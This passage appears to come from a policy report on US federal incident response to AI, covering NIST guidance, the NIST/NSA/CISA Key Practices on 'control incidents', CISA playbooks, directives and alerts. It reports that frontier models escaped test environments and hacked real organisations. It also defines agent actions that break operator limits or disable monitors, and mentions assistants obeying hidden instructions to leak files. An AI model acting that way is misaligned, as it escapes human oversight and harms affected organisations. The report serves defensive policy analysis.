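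The register might help responders most directly. If one agency's assistant followed hidden instructions, CISA could look up who else used the same product and warn them. NIST could set a common format for these records, but it writes guidance and could not force companies to submit them.

### The workshop report and the planned update

NIST announced the workshop's report, Internal Report 8621, on 2 November 2026. It gathers participants' views on current practice, existing guidance, gaps in preparedness and response, and the roles of the organisations involved. NIST's bulletin summarises the findings mainly as work still to do. NIST intends to update its incident response guidelines, including SP 800-61, and to explore new resources to help model developers prepare. The bulletin also lists work on monitoring and evidence collection, sharing incident information, and clearer coordination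 and responsibilities among developers, deployers and users.

The last item is a large gap because NIST has yet to settle who should preserve the evidence, who should tell whom, and who should switch the system off. When an agency's AI assistant leaks records, for example, the developer may be the only party that knows which version of the model was running, the agency has set the assistant's permissions, and an employee may be the first to notice something odd.

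The bulletin gives no date for the new SP 800-61, and the previous two revisions were more than twelve years apart. NIST might move faster this time, because Revision 3 is largely a table to which it could add recommendations on AI. However, unless NIST puts detailed procedures back into the guide, even a good update would give agencies priorities but leave the steps to CISA.

It is less clear what became of the recommendations on misuse and malfunction. The report examines those harms, along with "unintended actions", but the bulletin's list of future work has no separate item for them. That workstream may have become the resources for model developers. If so, the resources would help companies that build AI before they helped an agency whose purchased system had failed.

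### The October 2026 Key Practices

About two weeks before the bulletin, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA issued a document on incidents that AI agents themselves cause. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that over the summer OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies had disclosed that their models escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations and websites.

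NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) contains ten voluntary practices, primarily for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with limited human supervision. Hale (2026), in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*, adds that they are meant especially for unreleased models and models with reduced safeguards. The three agencies write that the practices "may also apply" to organisations that deploy such agents, which could include federal agencies. In its own announcement, NSA (2026) urged all organisations that use AI to adopt the practices, particularly network defenders and those who protect national security systems.

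The practices fall into five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. The agencies based them on NIST's Cybersecurity Framework and SP 800-61 Revision 3, and refer to specific outcomes in the framework throughout. This is close to the plan's request to add AI to existing doctrine. Reporting comes last, which would be too late for CISA's one-hour deadline if organisations followed the stages in order, but the agencies say organisations should consult the practices continuously.

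#### When the AI system is the source

The document's main contribution is its definition of an "SI control incident", in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the policies (which can be implicit), controls or security measures that an operator uses to set the limits of a task or ensure human oversight. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action, so an agent that obeys an attacker's hidden instructions does not qualify.

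In a footnote, NIST, NSA and CISA distinguish a control incident, in which the AI system is the source, from a cybersecurity incident, in which a system or information is the target. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's network on its own initiative. But a control incident can also involve unauthorised payments, messages to outsiders or movements of physical machinery. The agencies define near-misses too, which NIST's working definition of an AI-induced incident leaves out.

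| Term | Role of the AI system | Must harm have occurred? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI cybersecurity incident | Target | No, imminent danger is enough | Hidden instructions make an assistant leak files |
| AI-induced incident | Source of harm, or a tool for it | Yes | A chatbot encourages a user's self-harm |
| Control incident | Source | No, but the agent must break its operator's limits | An agent makes a payment nobody authorised |

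The definition helps with a case that CISA's 2021 incident playbook does not cover, in which an agent with valid credentials deletes records nobody asked it to delete. If the deletion is significant, it is a control incident even if the agency never wrote a rule against it. If an agency authorises an assistant to close benefit cases and it closes some wrongly, the definition probably does not apply, even if many families lose payments, because the assistant stayed within its limits.

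Responders also need to know whether an adversary directed the agent before they can classify the event, and they often won't know this early in an incident. A smaller complication is that NSA's press release describes control incidents as actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent, while under the joint definition an incident need not affect anyone outside the organisation. An agent disabling a monitor inside a laboratory clearly meets the joint definition but might not meet NSA's.

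"Notify Government" is the ninth practice, between coordinating with affected parties and sharing information publicly. The whole document is voluntary, so it does not legally require a developer to notify the government, even if the developer's agent has broken into another company's systems.

### Developers and response teams

The Key Practices meet part of NIST's assignment under the Action Plan, which included best practices and covered both the public and private sectors. Starting with developers also makes sense, since the summer's escapes happened in their test environments. But the document is not mainly for federal teams responding to a malfunctioning AI assistant at an agency, and it does not change what CISA's playbooks require of that agency.

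An agency could still use the advice that NIST, NSA and CISA give organisations, which is to set criteria and severity scores for control incidents, run drills, and open a channel for affected outsiders to report problems. According to Johnson, they also want senior executives to learn the risks and then take part in decisions to pause or restart a project. The 2021 playbook has no rule on who may disable a widely used AI tool, and an agency that adopted this advice would have one.

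The connection with professional response teams is weaker. Johnson reports that critics have asked why OpenAI and Anthropic rely so heavily on small research organisations, such as METR and Redwood Research, instead of established cybersecurity and incident response firms. The guidance encourages developers to work with independent outside auditors, who can find weaknesses in a developer's controls, but auditing is a different service from containing an incident.

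Raunak and Cihon repeated the plan's example of "fly-away kits" in May, but neither of their workstreams includes a kit, and NIST's November bulletin does not mention kits, specialist training or a response team. The closest equivalent in the workshop material is a draft investigation framework from CrowdStrike, a private company. NIST has announced plans for guidance and further consultation. Within those plans, the work on monitoring and evidence collection is most likely to lead to tools that a response team could carry.

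## CISA's playbooks and response capacity since the plan

CISA does not appear to have revised its response playbooks for AI. As of early December 2026, more than sixteen months after the Action Plan, the newest public edition was still the one from November 2021. CISA may have an internal draft, but it has apparently not announced one or given a date for one. It wrote both original playbooks in about six months, so it has had enough time to amend them.

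The consultation requirements the White House wanted have therefore not taken effect. The playbooks do not require an agency's security chief to consult the chief AI officer or NIST's AI centre during an incident. No civilian agency seems to have published an AI version of its own procedures either, but this is weaker evidence because agencies often keep such procedures internal, and a well-run one could have added AI without waiting for CISA.

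Neither the White House nor OMB seems to have set a deadline for the revision or assigned it to anyone. The nearest thing to a follow-up is Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. It directs agencies to harden federal infrastructure against AI-enabled risks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The law firm blog WSGR Data Advisor says the order also requires CISA to issue binding directives "and other guidance" to speed up the defence of civilian systems. Revised playbooks would count as such guidance, but the directive CISA issued eight days after the order was about patching.

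The update to the National Cyber Incident Response Plan is also late. The Biden administration ordered it in 2023, and CISA's *NCIRP 2024 Fact Sheet* (2023) gave the end of 2024 as the publication date. CISA was still taking comments on a draft in February 2025. In late August 2025 its web page, *The National Cyber Incident Response Plan (NCIRP)*, had only that draft and the 2016 original. CISA seems not to have published a final version since, so a large attack involving AI would probably still fall under the 2016 plan.

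### Staff losses and the June 2026 directive

CISA has lost roughly one-third of its staff, according to *House Democrats want answers on what CISA lost in workforce cuts* (DiMolfetta, 2026). In August 2026, House Democrats asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, to assess which capabilities CISA had lost. For incident response, this matters more than the number of people who left, because CISA needs some people to write procedures and others to help agencies under attack. The cuts could plausibly explain the missing revision, but CISA has not publicly said so.

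The agency could still issue binding orders. On 10 June 2026 it published Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which changes how civilian agencies decide what to patch first. It consolidates two older directives, including 22-01, the order on known exploited vulnerabilities that underlies the 2021 vulnerability playbook. Agencies must now ask four questions about each vulnerability:

- Is the affected system exposed to the public internet?
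- Is there evidence that attackers are already exploiting the flaw?
- Can an attacker fully automate the exploitation?
- Would it let the attacker take control of the system?

If all four answers are yes, the agency has three days to fix the flaw and must also carry out a "forensic triage" to find out whether an intruder has already got in, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. Less dangerous flaws can wait longer. Agencies had 60 days to update their processes and have 180 days, until 7 December 2026, to start meeting the new timelines. FedRAMP (2026), which authorises cloud services for federal use, announced in June that cloud providers have until the same date to adopt matching rules.

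CISA (2026) justified the directive partly on the grounds that AI "may further narrow the time defenders have" between the release of a patch and an attack on systems that lack it. Two CISA officials, Chris Butera and Jonathan Spring, wrote that AI was helping both researchers and adversaries find flaws much faster, while defenders were falling behind. They cited Verizon's finding that in 2025 organisations fully fixed only 26% of the vulnerabilities on CISA's list of known exploited flaws, down from 38% the year before. The median time for a complete fix rose to 43 days.

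CISA's answer was to do less unimportant patching. At one large agency it analysed, only 1% of vulnerabilities fell into the three-day window, and 60% could wait for the next system upgrade. Tod Beardsley, who once ran CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities, expected three-day deadlines to come up often and was "dubious" that more than a hundred agencies could meet them. The two views are closer than they seem, because 1% of a large agency's vulnerabilities can still be a lot of urgent work, especially if AI keeps raising the total.

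The directive helps with flaws in the software surrounding an agency's own AI systems, such as the server that runs a model. It does little about an assistant that follows hidden instructions, because a patch rarely fixes that problem. But the directive shows that CISA can impose new response duties without reissuing the playbooks. CISA could probably use the same power to make agencies record an assistant's prompts or name an official who may switch the assistant off.

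### CISA's credential leak

In May 2026 CISA had to respond to an incident of its own. A contractor had copied internal CISA files to a public repository on the code-sharing site GitHub. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reported that the repository, named "Private CISA", held 844 MB of data, including administrative credentials for three of the agency's cloud servers and a list of plaintext passwords. The security firm GitGuardian found the repository and, on 15 May, asked the journalist behind KrebsOnSecurity to help alert CISA. By then the repository had been public for almost six months.

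In a review published in July, two of CISA's senior technology officials wrote that staff acted "within moments" of the journalist's inquiry. Staff had the repository taken down, shut off CISA's software build environment, and revoked the contractor's access. Logs showed that nobody had used the credentials outside CISA's own systems and that no mission data had leaked. KrebsOnSecurity reported that CISA still took more than 48 hours to cancel the cloud keys and many other important secrets. Both accounts can be right, because taking down the repository does not disable keys that someone may already have copied. CISA conceded that replacing the keys took longer than it expected and blamed the complexity of its systems and their links with partners.

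Guillaume Valadon of GitGuardian said CISA had ignored nine automated alerts. But GitGuardian sends such alerts to the account that exposed the secrets, so they may have reached the contractor rather than CISA's security staff. CISA acknowledged that its reporting channels were poorly defined. Valadon praised the agency for publishing the review.

CISA's most relevant admission for AI is that it had a general incident playbook but had "missed creating a GitHub/Cloud playbook", and spent time writing one during the early stages of the response. CISA has not said that AI played any part in the leak, but the general playbook evidently did not tell responders enough about an unfamiliar kind of system, even at the agency that writes the government's procedures. An agency whose AI assistant leaks records would have similar trouble working out which credentials the assistant holds and what else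 depends on them. CISA advised others to prepare playbooks "for all anticipated needs", which include AI incidents, since the White House had anticipated them a year earlier.

### CISA's plans and the White House task force

By September CISA was rebuilding, with about 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, according to its acting director, Nick Andersen (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). He was prioritizing operational teams and regional staff, which should help agencies that need responders quickly but may do less for the slower work of rewriting doctrine. Geller (2026), in *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*, described the agency as close to filling those positions, so the staff losses may be partly temporary.

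On 26 October CISA published a ten-page strategy, "CISA 2030: Defend, Harden, Prevail". The agency will begin reviewing its core services within 60 days, make changes over the next 180 days and report on progress after a year. *CISA publishes strategy with eye on the next four years* (Starks, 2026) lists twelve objectives, none of which mentions AI or the playbooks. Two of the objectives, assessing emerging technologies and modernising "planning and exercises", could cover both. If CISA wants to revise the playbooks, the service review would be a good time to do it.

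Andersen wrote that CISA must act with "renewed purpose" and be ready to detect intruders quickly and "evict them decisively". But critics said budget cuts had left the agency understaffed in many of the areas the strategy emphasises. *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) also presented the schedule as part of rebuilding after the cuts. The first test will be whether the review leads CISA to add people or drop services.

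Two weeks later CISA gave its staff guidance on what senior officials need to know about major risks, national preparedness and the agency's own ability to respond. The guidance borrows terms from military and intelligence planning, according to *CISA outlines internal plan to swiftly address cyber, infrastructure threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026). It could help CISA decide faster where to send scarce responders. Because it is internal, it does not give other agencies any steps to follow.

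Meanwhile, the White House set up an AI task force that, by its own account, will ensure the government protects Americans from AI's cybersecurity risks. In early October, Geller (2026) wrote in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that CISA was "nowhere to be seen" in the project. A month later, CISA was still missing from public discussion of the task force. Experts interviewed for *As the White House touts its AI task force, CISA is conspicuously missing* (Geller, 2026) warned that without CISA, the task force could struggle to work with the companies that run critical infrastructure.

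CISA may have a role that the White House has not publicised, and it did contribute to federal AI work by co-writing the October Key Practices on AI agents that exceed their instructions. The experts' concern is still reasonable, because infrastructure operators already deal with CISA when they are attacked, and a task force without it would have to rebuild those relationships. CISA's absence could also affect the playbooks, because a White House group on AI security would be well placed to notice that no one was responsible for the Action Plan's request.

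### The alert on attackers' AI agents

CISA's most direct statement on AI and incident response came in its 30 November alert, *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026). CISA said it had "observed and responded to numerous incidents" in which attackers used AI agents to automate parts of their intrusions. The victims included federal civilian agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure organisations.

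A CISA spokesperson declined to tell Greig (2026), in *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*, how many federal agencies attackers had breached using AI agents. The departments of Defense, Treasury, Transportation, Justice and Agriculture had all disclosed breaches in the preceding weeks, as had the FBI and the CIA. Greig does not attribute those breaches to AI agents, and some may not have involved them. But attacks were becoming more common. Incident response firms told Reuters that they had seen between 30% and 100% more breaches over the previous month than a year earlier.

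According to CISA, the tools let attackers move faster and against more targets at once, but do not give them new techniques or new kinds of weakness to exploit. Most of its advice is therefore familiar: taking unnecessary systems off the internet, patching promptly, using login methods that resist phishing, limiting what each account can do, dividing networks into segments, and keeping logs where an intruder cannot alter them. CISA also told defenders to watch for sudden bursts of activity and for security tools that stop working.

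The advice on response is more specific. Organisations should write and rehearse playbooks for attacks by AI agents, including those that exploit public-facing systems, stolen identities, or exposed passwords and keys. Before an incident, they should decide who may take containment measures, and approve and test those measures. They should also practise collecting forensic evidence quickly.

Prior approval matters because attackers can move quickly. Canadian officials described cases in which attackers went from choosing a target to holding privileged access to its cloud systems in under three hours. At that pace, an agency doesn't have time to find out who has the authority to disconnect a system.

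CISA is asking every organisation to write playbooks for AI-enabled attacks while its own remain as they were in 2021. The alert's list of resources includes material from the FBI, Google, Microsoft and the British and Canadian governments, but not CISA's response playbooks. The 2021 incident playbook arguably already works for these attacks, because they involve an intruder, which meets its trigger, and responders still have to find and remove the intruder's access. But it does not account for an adversary that can try many routes at once and return within minutes of an eviction.

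### Attacks with AI and failures of an agency's own AI

Most of CISA's recent work addresses attackers who use AI against ordinary networks, where responders have to work faster but mostly with methods they know. The Action Plan's request to add "considerations for AI systems" to the playbooks, and to consult chief AI officers, makes most sense for incidents involving an agency's own AI, such as an assistant that leaks files or deletes records. Responders to those incidents need evidence, containment options and expertise that their procedures may not mention.

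| CISA publication | Attackers using AI | Incidents in an agency's own AI |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 26-04, June 2026 | Yes, through faster patching | Only flaws that agencies can patch |
| Key Practices, October 2026, with NIST and NSA | Not the main subject | Partly, but mainly for developers of AI agents |
| Alert, November 2026 | Yes | No |

This emphasis is defensible. CISA had seen numerous attacks in which AI agents were used against federal agencies, and it has not reported as many incidents in agencies' own AI systems. An understaffed agency should deal with the attacks already under way. But CISA would be slow to learn about incidents in agencies' AI systems, because agencies have no AI-specific procedure for recognising and recording them.

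Some events do not clearly belong to either group. Nextgov reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's agents had accessed data at the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission and tried to hack an Education Department website. Such an event would look much like any other intrusion to the affected agency, and the first steps of the 2021 playbook would be useful. Later steps would be harder to apply because there may be no human adversary to identify, and the quickest way to stop the activity may be to phone the developer.

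GAO's November 2026 technology assessment, *AI and Cybersecurity*, also gives more attention to attacks. It found that AI magnifies the reach and impact of traditional attacks, and it named agents that carry out several stages of an attack with little human input as an emerging trend. In one example, an attacker with little skill used several commercial AI services to exploit weak passwords and stolen credentials on a wide scale. This case supports CISA's view that basic security still stops many AI-enabled attacks.

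GAO also looked at what can go wrong when defenders use AI, which is closer to the Action Plan's concern with systems that fail. It offers policymakers 16 options, which it calls a menu rather than recommendations. One is a fallback for critical cybersecurity functions, such as rule-based tools or manual procedures, for when an AI system fails or produces results inconsistent with its purpose. Another is to require human authorisation before an AI system takes a consequential security action. Both would be sensible additions to a response playbook, and they would apply whether or not an attacker caused the failure. GAO limits them to cybersecurity, however, so a benefits agency would have to adapt the fallback to its own services. None of the 16 options mentions CISA's playbooks, although the experts GAO consulted listed "outdated frameworks" among the obstacles to using AI safely in defence.

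In early December 2026, two House Oversight subcommittees considered AI-enabled incidents. Nick Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology, a nonprofit research group, discussed three recent cyber incidents and one technology outage. Including the outage is useful because people lose a service in an outage just as they do in an attack. He told members that "we need Congressional leadership to shore up our institutions", according to the summary of *Upheaval, Action, Leadership* (Leiserson, 2026). Congress could fix the capacity problem, since CISA can amend a playbook by itself but depends on Congress for money and some of its legal authority.

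### Sharing information about AI vulnerabilities

The government has made more plans for sharing information than visible progress. It is unclear how far the defence, homeland security and intelligence officials named in Executive Order 14306 met their November 2025 deadline for bringing AI vulnerabilities into existing processes. Executive Order 14409 added a clearinghouse through which the Treasury, NSA and CISA would coordinate with AI and infrastructure companies to find software vulnerabilities and distribute patches. WSGR Data Advisor's summary suggests that the clearinghouse would handle flaws in software generally, many of which AI may now find. It would be less suited to sharing new ways of tricking AI assistants. It is also unclear whether the clearinghouse has started work.

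The Action Plan proposed that the Department of Homeland Security lead a new AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC). Companies in many industries already exchange warnings through such centres. The department does not seem to have opened this one by early December 2026. A separate, broader proposal in August would have designated AI as a critical infrastructure sector with CISA as its lead agency. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) reported supporters' argument that this would unlock federal services and resources for the industry. The designation would also have given AI developers a clear federal contact during an incident, but it would have added work for CISA, which had just lost a third of its staff.

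In September CISA was also finalising a regulation on incident reporting and setting up a new structure for coordinating with companies, according to Geller. On 12 November the White House task force discussed how to encourage operators in banking, energy and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to a Reuters report relayed by EconoTimes in *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026).

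Companies' willingness to report depends partly on the legal protections in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which in mid-November 2026 was again close to expiring. Business groups want Congress to put a ten-year renewal into the annual defence bill, but a standoff over the law has lasted more than a year (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). If the law lapses, companies will have less legal protection for sharing details of AI-powered attacks when the White House wants more of them reported.
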